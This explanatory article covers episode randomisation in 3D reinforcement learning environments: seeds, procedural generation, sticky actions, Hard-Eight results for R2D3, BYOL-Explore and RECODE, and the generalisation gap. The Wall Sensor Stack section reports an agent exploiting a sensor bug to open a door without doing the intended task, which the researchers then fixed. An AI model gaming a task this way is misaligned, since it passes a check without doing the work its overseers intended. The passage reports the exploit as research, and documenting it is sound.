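# Randomising episodes in 3D environments to test whether trained agents generalise

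## What does it mean to randomise episodes, and why do it?

Randomising episodes means changing a simulated scene each time a learning agent starts a new attempt at a task. The changes might include the agent's starting position and direction, the colour of the walls, and the location of the object it has to find. Researchers do this in three-dimensional environments such as mazes, game worlds and simulated kitchens, partly to test whether an agent has learned a task or only memorised one run through it, and partly to train agents that cope with variety. These two purposes are easy to confuse, and how to interpret an agent's score depends on which one the researchers had.

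### Agent, environment, reset

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical signal of success. At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, and chooses an *action*, such as a small turn to the left. The environment, the program that simulates the world, works out the consequences and sends back the next observation and a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or time-out, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions (nowadays usually a neural network). Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

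Between two episodes, a *reset* puts the world into a starting state. *Env*, the Farama Foundation's reference page for a widely used programming interface called Gymnasium, explains that this state is made partly random so that the agent explores more of the possible situations and learns a policy that is not tied to one of them. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind's environments built on the Unity game engine, in which a reset typically draws the starting state from a stationary distribution, meaning that the odds of each starting state stay the same from the first episode to the last. If the odds changed, an average over a thousand episodes would combine results from several different tests.

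### One reset, step by step

Miniworld, a small library for building 3D rooms, gives a simple example of the procedure. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete generator for one such room. Its three instructions build a rectangular room, place a red box (the goal) at random, and place the agent at random.

The random layout of this room depends on a *seed*, the number that starts the formula computers usually use to generate random numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so resetting the room with seed 42 today and again next year gives the same box position and the same starting *pose* (position and orientation) for the agent. The Farama page advises passing a seed once, right after creating the environment, and never again. Later resets continue the same sequence, so every episode gets a new scene but the whole series is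 repeatable. Passing 42 at every reset would undo the randomisation, because the agent would get the same room every time.

Next, the generator turns the random numbers into a *level*, one concrete scene. Making levels by program is called *procedural generation*, and each feature that the program draws afresh is a *randomised factor*. The red-box room has very few randomised factors. ProcTHOR, a generator of furnished houses built at the Allen Institute for AI (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022), has many more. It draws a floor plan, doors, lighting, materials and furniture. For wall materials, it chooses with equal probability between plain paint in one of 40 colours and one of 122 textures such as brick or tile, and in 35% of houses all the rooms share one material. To furnish a room, it picks an empty rectangle of floor, usually (80% of the time) the largest. It then puts in an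 object that fits, subtracts the space that the object takes up, and repeats.

Some draws produce impossible scenes, which the generator must discard. If a short dining table intersects its own chairs, for example, ProcTHOR draws the furniture group again until nothing overlaps. It also leaves 35 centimetres of clearance around objects in the middle of a room and 50 centimetres in front of those along a wall, so that an agent can get past. Other rules keep the houses plausible, such as never putting a fridge in a bathroom. Deitke and colleagues want this plausibility because a toilet that could be anywhere would be much harder for an agent to find. But the houses therefore vary only within the rules, and an agent can come to depend on any regularity that the generator never breaks.

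Finally the agent gets its first observation. In Miniworld this is by default a colour image of 80 by 60 pixels, from the agent's viewpoint. The image does not include the seed, the floor plan or the box's coordinates. If the box lies behind the agent, the first image shows only wall and floor, and the agent has to turn to find it. The agent has eight actions, including turning, moving forward or back, and picking things up. According to Farama Foundation's *Design and Customization*, a page of the Miniworld documentation, the default reward is zero until the agent completes the task, so an agent that runs out of time gets nothing. An agent that completes the task gets a reward of at most 1, which shrinks a little with every step it needed.

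### What goes wrong without it

The need for randomising episodes became clear on a much simpler platform, the Arcade Learning Environment, which offers dozens of Atari 2600 games and was the standard testbed for reinforcement learning in the 2010s. The console has no system clock to seed random numbers, so its games are deterministic (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019, *Obstacle Tower*). Each game always starts in the same state, and in almost all of them the same sequence of button presses always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore do well by *open-loop replay*, which means repeating a stored list of actions without using what is on the screen.

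Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, studied a program that does essentially this, which they call the Brute. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried, together with the images that followed them. In a deterministic game, trying a branch once is enough to know what score it gives. The Brute follows the best branch it has found and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. Machado and colleagues compared it with established learning methods, including Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the neural-network method behind the best-known Atari successes. They then repeated the comparison with *sticky actions*, where at every step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The average scores after 50 million frames of play were as follows.

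| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Even under deterministic rules, the Brute lost to DQN in three of these five games. But it scored about twice as high as DQN in the other two, and Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, under a different protocol, in which it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Deterministic scores alone could not show which agents were reacting to the game. Adding sticky actions made the difference visible, because DQN's scores barely changed while the Brute lost most of its score in all five games.

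Sticky actions break a stored list by delaying its changes from one action to another. A sticky step does no harm where the list repeats an action, but a list with twenty changes gets through without a delay with probability 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, adopted the remedy by switching sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, this setting typically lowered scores somewhat but did not change the ranking of the tested learning methods.

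An older remedy was to begin each test episode with a random number of *no-ops*, actions that do nothing, so that the agent takes over at a slightly different moment. Another was to start from a random point in a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues found both wanting. Each varies only the starting state and leaves everything after it deterministic, and programs like the Brute still perform well. The likely reason is that the Brute's histories include images. With at most k no-ops there are at most k + 1 different starts, and the program can store a good continuation for each and pick the right one once the images differ. (In Freeway, no-ops have no effect at all.)

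This objection matters for 3D environments, because redrawing the scene at reset also varies the starting state. In many such environments, everything after the reset is as deterministic as in an Atari game. A randomised 3D test is protected by having many different starts that call for different actions. On that basis, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) judge in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* that a memorised action sequence would be unlikely to earn even partial success on a new episode of their 3D tasks. Juliani and colleagues likewise expected the Brute to do poorly on unseen levels of Obstacle Tower, a 3D game whose floors come from a generator. Both expectations are based on the design of the tasks, though it is hard to see how they could be wrong when there are many levels.

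Sticky actions do not change the level. An agent that always plays the same level under sticky actions has to watch the screen, but it only has to learn that level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that an earlier study of computer-generated mazes found that agents have a high capacity to memorise the levels they train on, and that sticky actions and random starts often fail to prevent this.

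### Between memorising and mastering

So memorisation is a matter of degree. An agent that earns a high return in the red-box room could be relying purely on memory, on general skill, or on some mix of the two.

Closest to pure memory is replay: twelve steps forward, three turns left, four steps forward. Any change of start pose defeats it.

An agent can also *recognise* a level and recall its solution. If it trained on a hundred fixed rooms, the brick wall with a dark doorway may identify one of them, and the stored solution for that room is to turn right. Because such an agent uses its camera at every step, it can recover from a sticky action and cope with random starts in any of those hundred rooms, but it has no stored solution for a new room.

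An agent can also fall between memorisation and general skill, by learning a rule that responds to the scene but works only in familiar scenes. For example, an agent that heads for the reddest patch in the image will find the box in every room with nothing else red in it. It has not memorised any room, and it may score perfectly on thousands of new rooms from the same generator, but a red curtain would still fool it. An agent with general skill would find the box wherever it is and whatever surrounds it, though no finite test can fully establish that an agent has this skill.

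These cases are difficult to tell apart from scores alone. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below a random policy on others. Training on four levels produced high scores on all four but only marginally improved scores on other levels. The below-random scores suggest that the agents had learned habits that were harmful in unfamiliar layouts, but recall of known levels and a rule too narrow for new ones would both produce this pattern. More varied training seems to help agents generalise. Zhang (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, reports that agents in simulated environments generalise well once the training data are diverse enough, though overfitting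 was more prominent when the observations came from natural images.

### Randomising to train and randomising to test

*Domain randomisation* is the deliberate use of random variation in training. *MiniWorld* (2019), the Pointers Gone Wild blog post that introduced the library, describes it as varying the environment's parameters at random so that a neural network does not overfit to the simulation.

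The best-known early demonstration was a robot vision system trained without reinforcement learning. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple objects on a table, using only simulated images. For each image they randomised the object positions, camera, lights, number of distracting objects and textures. The textures were deliberately unrealistic, consisting of flat random colours, gradients and checks. They hoped that, with enough variation in training, the real world would amount to one more variant for the network. On photographs of a real table, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, which was small enough for a robot to grasp the objects.

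However, the same network was off by only 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on the randomised simulated images it was trained on. If Tobin and colleagues had reported only that figure, they would have understated the error in the test on a real table by a factor of three to five, despite the randomisation.

The same thing happens with agents. Suppose an agent trained only in rooms with grey walls is tested in rooms with a hundred random wall colours. A high score is evidence that it generalises to new colours, since nothing in its training forced it to ignore wall colour. An agent trained on those hundred colours may get an identical score on the same test, but its score shows that it has learned to handle the variation it practised on. That may be all anyone needs to know if the agent will only ever work in such rooms, but it is very little evidence of how the agent would handle a colour, or any other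 change, that the generator never produced.

Even when training and testing use the same generator, the test can use different levels. *Held-out levels* are levels that experimenters keep out of training and use only for testing. For Obstacle Tower, Juliani and colleagues recommend training on 100 fixed seeds and testing on five others. Memorising the 100 training towers then doesn't help an agent with the layout of a new one, but with only five test towers, one unusually easy tower could shift the average considerably. Deitke and colleagues provide 10,000 houses for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They also hold out some furniture. When a type of object has more than five 3D models, about a sixth of those models appear only in the test houses. Types with five or fewer models, such as toilets, may appear in any of the sets, so a new test house can still contain familiar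 objects.

The robot benchmark *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses randomisation for both training and testing, and keeps the two uses separate. A simulated arm has to pick out the object that a written instruction names. Lighting and surface materials can change at every reset to make the trained system more robust. Experimenters can also share one seed across episodes to keep the object layout fixed while they vary a single factor, such as the table surface. One set of test episodes uses object categories and models from training but held-out seeds, another uses new models of familiar categories, and a third uses categories that the system never trained on.

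The held-out seeds produce new scenes of the kind the system trained on, while the new models and categories change what is in the scene. Obstacle Tower has a similar harder setting, in which agents train on floors in "Ancient" and "Moorish" styles and are then tested on held-out towers in an "Industrial" style.

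## How do agents fare on 3D tasks that are randomised every episode?

DeepMind's Hard-Eight suite consists of eight 3D tasks that use a newly generated level for every episode, in both training and testing. Gulcehre and colleagues introduced it in 2019 together with an agent, R2D3, that learned six of the tasks with the help of human demonstrations. The three established methods they compared it with learned none. Later agents did about as well without demonstrations, though as of 2023 there was still one task that none of them had learned.

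In every task the agent has to reach a large apple, and in all but one task the apple is the only positive reward. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*, because the agent gets no sign of progress until it has completed a long series of steps correctly. The agent also sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember what it has turned away from.

### The Baseball task

In Baseball, the agent starts in a small room with a stick, a sensor, a closed door, and a ball on top of a high plinth. The apple is in the next room. The agent has to

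1. find the stick,
2. pick it up,
3. knock the ball off the plinth,
4. pick up the ball,
5. touch the sensor with the ball, which opens the door,
6. walk through the door,
7. collect the apple, which ends the episode.

Each of these steps takes several actions. At each moment the agent gets an image of 96 by 72 pixels, plus a few readings such as whether it is holding something, and chooses one of 46 actions. It can move and turn, quickly or slowly, with or without gripping. It can also rotate a held object, or move an invisible hand nearer or further away. The hand points wherever the agent looks, so to pick up the stick, the agent has to turn until the stick comes into view, walk up to it, aim at it and grip. Human players took an average of about 490 frames per episode. An agent that acts at random will almost never complete all seven steps, and it gets no reward for the first six.

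Each reset changes the agent's start pose, the positions of the stick and the plinth, and the materials and colours of the walls, floor and objects. The sensor's position is not listed among these changes, so the second half of the task may vary less than the first.

### What changes from episode to episode

All eight tasks randomise the agent's start pose. The other factors that Gulcehre and colleagues list differ a good deal from task to task.

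| Task | What the agent has to do | Randomised factors besides start pose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock a ball off a plinth and use it to open a door | Wall, floor and object materials and colours; positions of stick and plinth |
| Drawbridge | Choose the most rewarding path across platforms, spending one key per bridge | Wall, floor, ceiling and object materials and colours; positions of small apples |
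| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of movable blocks and find a ramp | Wall, floor and object materials and colours |
| Push Blocks | Push the block that matches the sensor's colour into a recess | Wall, floor and object materials and colours; object positions; colour the sensor requires |
| Remember Sensor | See a sensor's colour, go down a long hallway, bring back a matching block | Colour the sensor requires; number, positions, shapes and materials of the blocks |
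| Throw Across | Throw one key across a gap, carry the other around it, open two doors | Wall, floor and object materials and colours; sensor colours and materials; positions of both keys |
| Wall Sensor | Touch a wall sensor with a key to open a door | Positions of sensor and key |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two keys so that one keeps touching the sensor | Wall, floor and object materials and colours; positions of sensor and both keys |

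The list of randomised features for Wall Sensor includes no materials or colours. The list for Navigate Cubes includes only materials, colours and the start pose, so the wall of blocks, the ramp and the apple may well be in the same place every time. In their general description of the suite, Gulcehre and colleagues say that the shapes, colours and positions of objects change every episode, but shape is listed for only one task, Remember Sensor. If the lists are complete, success on Navigate Cubes is evidence about a much narrower range of variation than success on Push Blocks.

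The randomised factors also affect the agent's task in different ways. A new wall colour changes the image but not the right actions, while moving the stick changes the route. In Push Blocks, the required colour determines which block is correct, and pushing a wrong block into the recess makes the level impossible to complete. An agent that had mastered pushing could still fail most episodes if it ignored the sensor's colour.

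### How R2D3 learns

R2D3 is short for Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN from Demonstrations. Like DQN on Atari, it uses *Q-learning*, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action would lead to, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries a summary of what it has seen from one step to the next. The agent can therefore take into account a sensor it saw earlier that is now behind it.

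During training, 256 copies of the agent, called actors, play in parallel. Each acts at random at its own rate, from less than 0.1% to 40% of the time, so some explore far more than others. Their experience goes into one store, and a second store holds 100 demonstrations of the task by three human players. A central learner updates the network using batches of 32 sequences, each 80 steps long. Each sequence comes from the human demonstrations with a small probability, the *demo ratio*, and otherwise from the agent's experience.

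The best ratio turned out to be tiny. Gulcehre and colleagues tried four ratios on six tasks with five training runs each, 120 agents in all, and the lower ratios consistently did better overall. On Baseball, Navigate Cubes, Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack, the best value was 1/256. At that ratio only about one batch in eight contains any human data. (On Drawbridge and Wall Sensor, the ratio made little difference.)

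So R2D3 does little imitation, and the demonstrations seem to work by steering its own exploration towards things worth trying. In Push Blocks, after 5 billion steps and long before it could solve the task reliably, R2D3 already spent its time in the useful parts of the room and moved the blocks around. The same agent without demonstrations wandered at random. In Baseball, R2D3 quickly learned to pick up and raise the stick, while agents without demonstrations rarely touched it and did so even less as training went on. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a larger share of demonstrations may make the agent overfit to them and generalise less well. That is plausible because 100 demonstrations show at most 100 of the possible starting situations.

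### What R2D3 achieved

For the main comparison, Gulcehre and colleagues trained five agents per task from different random initialisations, for at least 10 billion steps. R2D3 learned every task except Remember Sensor and Throw Across.

"Learned" covers quite different results, however. On Drawbridge, Navigate Cubes and Wall Sensor, all five runs took off quickly. On Baseball, three of five agents were earning the reward in almost every episode after 4 billion steps, while the other two had trouble hitting the ball off the plinth. Push Blocks needed about 20 billion steps before reward started to drive any learning. And on Wall Sensor Stack, one run succeeded and the other four stayed flat. (An agent counted as successful if it collected the apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes.)

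R2D3 reached or exceeded human performance on four tasks, but Gulcehre and colleagues list different tasks in the main text and the appendix. Both lists include Baseball, Navigate Cubes and Wall Sensor, but the fourth task is Drawbridge in the main text and Wall Sensor Stack in the appendix. The main text is probably right if the comparison is between averages. The apple seems to be worth 10 points, since the human players averaged 5.4 points on Throw Across with a success rate of 54%. Only one of R2D3's five runs on Wall Sensor Stack succeeded, so its average could not have been much above 2, compared with 8.6 for the humans. The appendix's list may be based on the one successful run.

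By the same arithmetic, the human players' average of 7.8 points on Baseball means they failed about one attempt in five, so the human standard is not very demanding. They used a keyboard and mouse mapped onto the agent's 46 actions, which made it awkward to rotate a held object, and rotating the stick is a large part of Baseball. Some of R2D3's advantage came from handling the controls more fluently.

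The two failures had different causes. Gulcehre and colleagues first thought that memory might explain both, because R2D3 starts each stored sequence with a blank internal state and has only 40 steps to fill it before learning begins. But nearly half of the Throw Across demonstrations had also ended in failure. When the team added 30 more and trained on all 130, every run solved the task, with no reported change to the memory. The Remember Sensor failure was harder to fix. The team gave the agent a stored internal state instead of a blank one, and shortened the episode by repeating each chosen action four times instead of twice. The agent then learned to fetch a block and carry it back to the hallway, but it picked a random block, so it solved the task only occasionally.

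All of these scores come from levels made by the same generator as the training levels. Gulcehre and colleagues did not hold out any levels, colours or object shapes for testing. If an episode lasts around 1,000 steps, 10 billion steps amount to ten million episodes. The agent could hardly memorise that many levels, but it will almost certainly have met every colour and material the generator can produce. The scores therefore measure how well R2D3 handles new levels within the range it trained on.

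### Why the other agents failed

Gulcehre and colleagues compared R2D3 with three other methods. R2D2 is R2D3 without demonstrations, and it never earned a positive reward on any task. DQfD is R2D3 without recurrence, so it reacts to the current observation without remembering earlier ones. *Behavioural cloning* trains a recurrent network to predict the human's action at each step, and the agent gets no practice of its own. DQfD and behavioural cloning occasionally earned some reward on Drawbridge and Navigate Cubes, but too rarely to show up in the graphs.

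The experiment does not show that these methods cannot cope with levels that keep changing. An agent like R2D2 that has never found an apple has no success to generalise from. It would probably have failed at Baseball even if the room had been identical every time, since it would still have had to complete all seven steps by chance before learning that any of them was useful. DQfD may also have failed because it has no memory.

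Behavioural cloning's failure is the most likely to be a real failure to generalise, because a cloned agent does not have to find the reward for itself. It learns from 100 demonstrations, and new levels differ from all of them. But a cloned agent can also fail in a fixed room if small errors take it into positions the human players never reached, because the demonstrations don't show how to get out of them.

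Separating these causes would require running the same tasks with the same level in every episode. If behavioural cloning solved Baseball in a fixed room but failed when the room changed between episodes, the variable starts would be the cause. Gulcehre and colleagues argue that an agent can learn very efficiently by tracking a demonstration when the starting conditions are fixed, so demonstration-based methods would probably have done better in fixed rooms. However, they report no such comparison on Hard-Eight.

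### The faulty sensor in Wall Sensor Stack

In Wall Sensor Stack, the door stays open only while a key touches the sensor. The agent can't hold the key there and walk through the door at the same time, so the intended solution is to stack the two keys with one resting against the sensor. All the human players did this.

R2D3 instead learned to press a key against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the key was gone. It could then walk through the open door without stacking anything. No demonstration contained this trick, so the agent must have discovered it through its own exploration.

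Randomising the materials, the start pose, and the positions of the sensor and both keys did not prevent the exploit, because the sensor had the same fault in every level. An agent that could find the sensor and press a key against it correctly could use the trick wherever the sensor was. The exploit was as general as any legitimate skill, so testing on more random levels would only have confirmed that the agent could open the door. The agent's behaviour revealed the bug. Gulcehre and colleagues then repaired the sensor and checked that R2D3 could learn to stack the keys properly.

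### Later agents without demonstrations

Three years later, *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) dropped the human demonstrations and rewarded the agent for curiosity. The agent's network compresses each image into a list of numbers. It then predicts the compressed versions of up to ten future images from what the agent has seen so far and the actions it takes next. The agent gets a bonus where the predictions are bad. A ball falling off a plinth is hard to predict the first few times, so the agent gets a bonus for making it fall again. As the predictions improve, that bonus shrinks and the agent can get a larger one by trying other things.

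The total reward is the task reward plus 0.01 times the bonus, after scaling. Guo and colleagues also made the setting harder by training one agent on all eight tasks together. Each episode used a randomly chosen task, and the agent received a short written instruction for it.

*RECODE*, the method in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023), rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. It groups similar situations into clusters and counts visits to each cluster. Counting individual images would not work here, because the colours and positions change every episode and the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. RECODE judges similarity using a network trained to infer the agent's actions from what the agent saw. Wall colour is of little use for this inference, because no action can change it.

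The scores below are averages over three training runs. The human averages come from Guo and colleagues and differ slightly from the 2019 figures. The "no curiosity" agent uses the same learning algorithm as BYOL-Explore but gets only the task reward.

| Task | Human | No curiosity | BYOL-Explore | RECODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 7.90 | 0.01 | 9.94 | 10.00 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | 0.00 | 11.38 | 12.86 |
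| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | 3.95 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 4.06 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Throw Across | 5.70 | 0.00 | 8.46 | 9.72 |
| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | 0.02 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.00 |

BYOL-Explore beat the human average on four tasks and came close on Drawbridge. These are its highest scores at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate its performance. The two right-hand columns are also not directly comparable, because RECODE used a separately trained agent for each task. A version of RECODE trained on all eight tasks together succeeded on one fewer task than BYOL-Explore.

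*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* reports that RECODE exceeds human level on six of the eight tasks, including Push Blocks for the first time, but the averages it reports are above human level on only five. On Push Blocks, RECODE averaged 4.06, less than half the human score, and results varied widely between runs.

The "no curiosity" column helps answer the question that the 2019 baselines left open. On Baseball, the agent without curiosity scored 0.01 and BYOL-Explore scored 9.94, although the levels varied just as much for both. So the variable starts alone can't explain the plain agent's near-zero score. Its main problem was very likely that it never found the apple, and the same probably goes for R2D2. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of exploration, because learning to predict future images also improves how the network represents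 what it sees, which could help it cope with new levels. Still, later use of the suite fits this explanation. *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2023), which also ran experiments on the suite, describes it as a common test bed for exploration.

The type of curiosity also matters. Guo and colleagues tested Random Network Distillation, an older method that rewards the agent for seeing unfamiliar images. It scored the full 10 points on Navigate Cubes and less than 1 point on every other task. They argue that it drives the agent to visit new places, which is enough to find a way through a wall of blocks, whereas the other tasks require experimenting with objects. Navigate Cubes is also one of the tasks with the fewest listed random factors, and the only one where the agent without curiosity made much progress.

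Push Blocks and Remember Sensor, the two tasks where the agent has to match a block to a colour that changes from episode to episode, have remained difficult. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is the greater variety of objects and the need to remember earlier cues. R2D3's behaviour suggests that the matching itself is a large part of the problem. After 12 billion steps on Push Blocks, it often pushed blocks into the recess but had not yet learned that the colours must match, and on Remember Sensor it carried back random blocks. In both tasks it had learned the physical routine, which works the same way in every level, but not the rule for choosing a block.

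## What does a good score on randomised episodes rule out?

From a high score like R2D3's on Baseball, it is natural to argue as follows:

1. The scene differs in every episode.
2. A fixed list of actions would therefore fail.
3. The agent succeeds.
4. So the agent is using what it sees.

The argument's premises hold in some tasks but not in others. Even where they hold, "using what it sees" means much less than having general skill.

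### Does the scene differ in a way that matters?

If there are only a few scenes, an agent can memorise them all. The random no-ops on Atari had this weakness, since they gave only 30 possible starting states according to *First return, then explore* (2020).

A stored list of actions fails only when new start poses and object positions change which actions the agent needs. Suppose a reset rotates the whole red-box room, including the agent, by a random angle. The coordinates change, but the box is still one turn to the left and three steps ahead, so the old list still works. It also works if the only change is that a chair moves in a corner the agent never visits, or that the agent's start shifts by less than the task tolerates.

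An agent that replays a list of actions ignores the image, so changing a room's colours and materials won't affect how well it crosses the room. Repainting can cause an agent to fail if it recognises a level by its appearance and recalls the solution, but whether it fails depends on how it matches images.

A good score after modest changes in a scene's appearance does little to rule out recall. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of matching on a robot arm that had learned to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. They left the cup in a position from training and changed the rest of the scene, for example by adding a roll of tape or a hammer, altering the light, or replacing one camera's view with an irrelevant picture. The crudest method, a pixel-by-pixel search for the most similar stored image, still found the right stored movement in six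 of seven altered scenes.

### Would a fixed list fail?

For Hard-Eight and Obstacle Tower, the claim that a memorised sequence would fail rests on the design of the tasks. *Video2DoorTraversal* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether one fails in a door-opening task. A simulated robot, a wheeled base with legs and an arm, has to turn a door handle, push the door open and drive through. The starting positions of robot and door vary, as do the friction of the hinge and handle, the door's resistance and the camera angles. The robot's success over 256 trials on 20 doors was as follows:

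| Method | Trials in which the robot got through |
|---|---|
| Repeat one stored movement | 14.06% |
| Locate the handle and shift the stored movement to fit | 53.13% |
| Trained policy that responds to its cameras throughout | 97.27% |

Replaying the fixed list mostly failed, so replay cannot explain the trained policy's score. But it still worked in about one trial in seven, so a score of 15% on this test would be no evidence that an agent had learned to react to anything. One trained method in the comparison, adapted from an earlier system called DoorGym, scored 12.5%, slightly worse than replay.

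The middle row matters for step 4. This method uses its cameras only to locate the handle. The rest is a stored movement, which was enough for more than half the doors.

Replay can also fail for reasons unrelated to randomisation. In *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for dexterous robot manipulation, the researchers restored the starting state of each of 4,112 recorded demonstrations and replayed the recorded actions in the same version of the simulator. Only 78% of the replays succeeded, with 98% succeeding for opening and closing things but 65% for inserting and assembling them, probably because tiny differences in the simulation add up when objects stay in contact. Some of the failed replays in the door experiment may have the same cause. Replaying the stored movement on an unchanged door would show how many do.

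A plan made in advance also does well on some tasks. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint back and forth in a wave. They could compute all the target positions before the robot took a step, although a low-level controller still steered each joint to its target. Over five standard tasks, this did about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, but not as well as the stronger method SAC. A good score on these tasks therefore doesn't show whether an agent reacts to what it observes. SAC's performance fell quickly when Raffin and colleagues added noise to one of its sensors, so it was relying on an input that the wave-driven robots had managed without.

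### Does success mean that the agent is looking?

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without cameras to reach a point inside 3D copies of real houses. The point was specified relative to the start, such as five metres north and two metres west, and the only sensor reported the agent's position and heading. In houses it had never entered, the blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, compared with 94.0% for an earlier agent that had a depth camera and a larger set of training houses.

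The success rates alone did not make it clear that one agent was blind, but its routes were less efficient. It scored 62.9% on a measure of path efficiency, compared with 83.0% for the sighted agent. The blind agent spent most of its time near walls and could detect collisions from its own movement. Without memory, it almost never reached the goal. Success on new levels can therefore show that an agent uses some observation, but to show that it uses images, researchers have to remove the images or choose a task that is impossible without them.

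In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house, using coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode. It learned the shortest paths through that house and succeeded there every time, but it never succeeded in other houses. The agent had memorised the house even though it was responding to its position at every step, as step 4 requires.

Agents can memorise a great many levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built grid mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. In one version, they randomly assigned each object in each training maze to be good or bad. An agent could not use a general rule to choose what to collect, so it needed memory to score highly in training. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still earned about 2.0 of a possible 2.1 points on those mazes,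 but scored slightly below zero on new ones.

Random starting positions within each maze neither prevented nor revealed this overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on small sets of mazes, then retested them on the same mazes with random starts, sticky actions or both. The scores stayed high, although the same agents did badly on new mazes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

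### Contexts and the generalisation gap

To compare tests of this kind, it helps to have a notation for which levels the agent trained on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the *contextual Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The contextual version adds a *context* c, which determines the level. An episode then goes like this:

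1. At reset, the environment draws a context c with probability p(c).
2. It draws a starting state s with probability p(s | c).
3. The agent receives an observation φ(s, c) and chooses an action a.
4. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, c) and gives a reward that may also depend on c.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the episode ends. The context never changes before the next reset.

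In the red-box room, c could be the seed or a list of values such as the box's position, the agent's start pose and the wall colour. The agent may or may not observe c directly. Fixing c gives an ordinary Markov decision process, that is, a single level.

Let C_train be the set of contexts available in training and C_test the set used for the test. Write J(π, C) for the average return of a policy π over contexts drawn from the set C. The *generalisation gap* is then

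Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with image-processing networks on the ordinary version of their simplest mazes, where good objects were always good. Agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes whether they had trained on 10 mazes or 10,000. On new mazes, those trained on 10 averaged −0.1 and those trained on 10,000 averaged 2.1.

A well-known flaw of the gap is that a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is near zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues for this reason that researchers should also report a random agent's score on both sets of levels. The gap can also be zero for an agent that generalises poorly if the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels. It is zero by definition if C_train and C_test are the same set, as in Hard-Eight, which uses one unrestricted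 generator for both. Kirk and colleagues recommend using test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between two methods with similar test scores.

### Three ways to choose the training levels

When a generator accepts only a seed, the experimenter's main choice is how many seeds to train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols.

Training on one context and testing on the whole range is the hardest setup for the agent. They knew of no benchmark with a purely seed-controlled generator that did this, probably because it is so difficult. More recently, *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each agent on a single layout from the grid-world library Minigrid and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The researchers wanted to predict from an agent's network how well the agent would generalise, so they needed both failures and successes. Training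 on several layouts would have given them too few scores near zero.

The usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of 16 two-dimensional games, is to train agents on a *small set* of contexts. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still used it, training agents on the first 200 levels of each game and testing them on later ones. A set is "small" if an agent can do well on it without doing well on other levels, so even a set of many thousands can be small. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on 20,000 random mazes, ranging from 3 to 25 cells across, still did considerably better on those mazes than on new ones.

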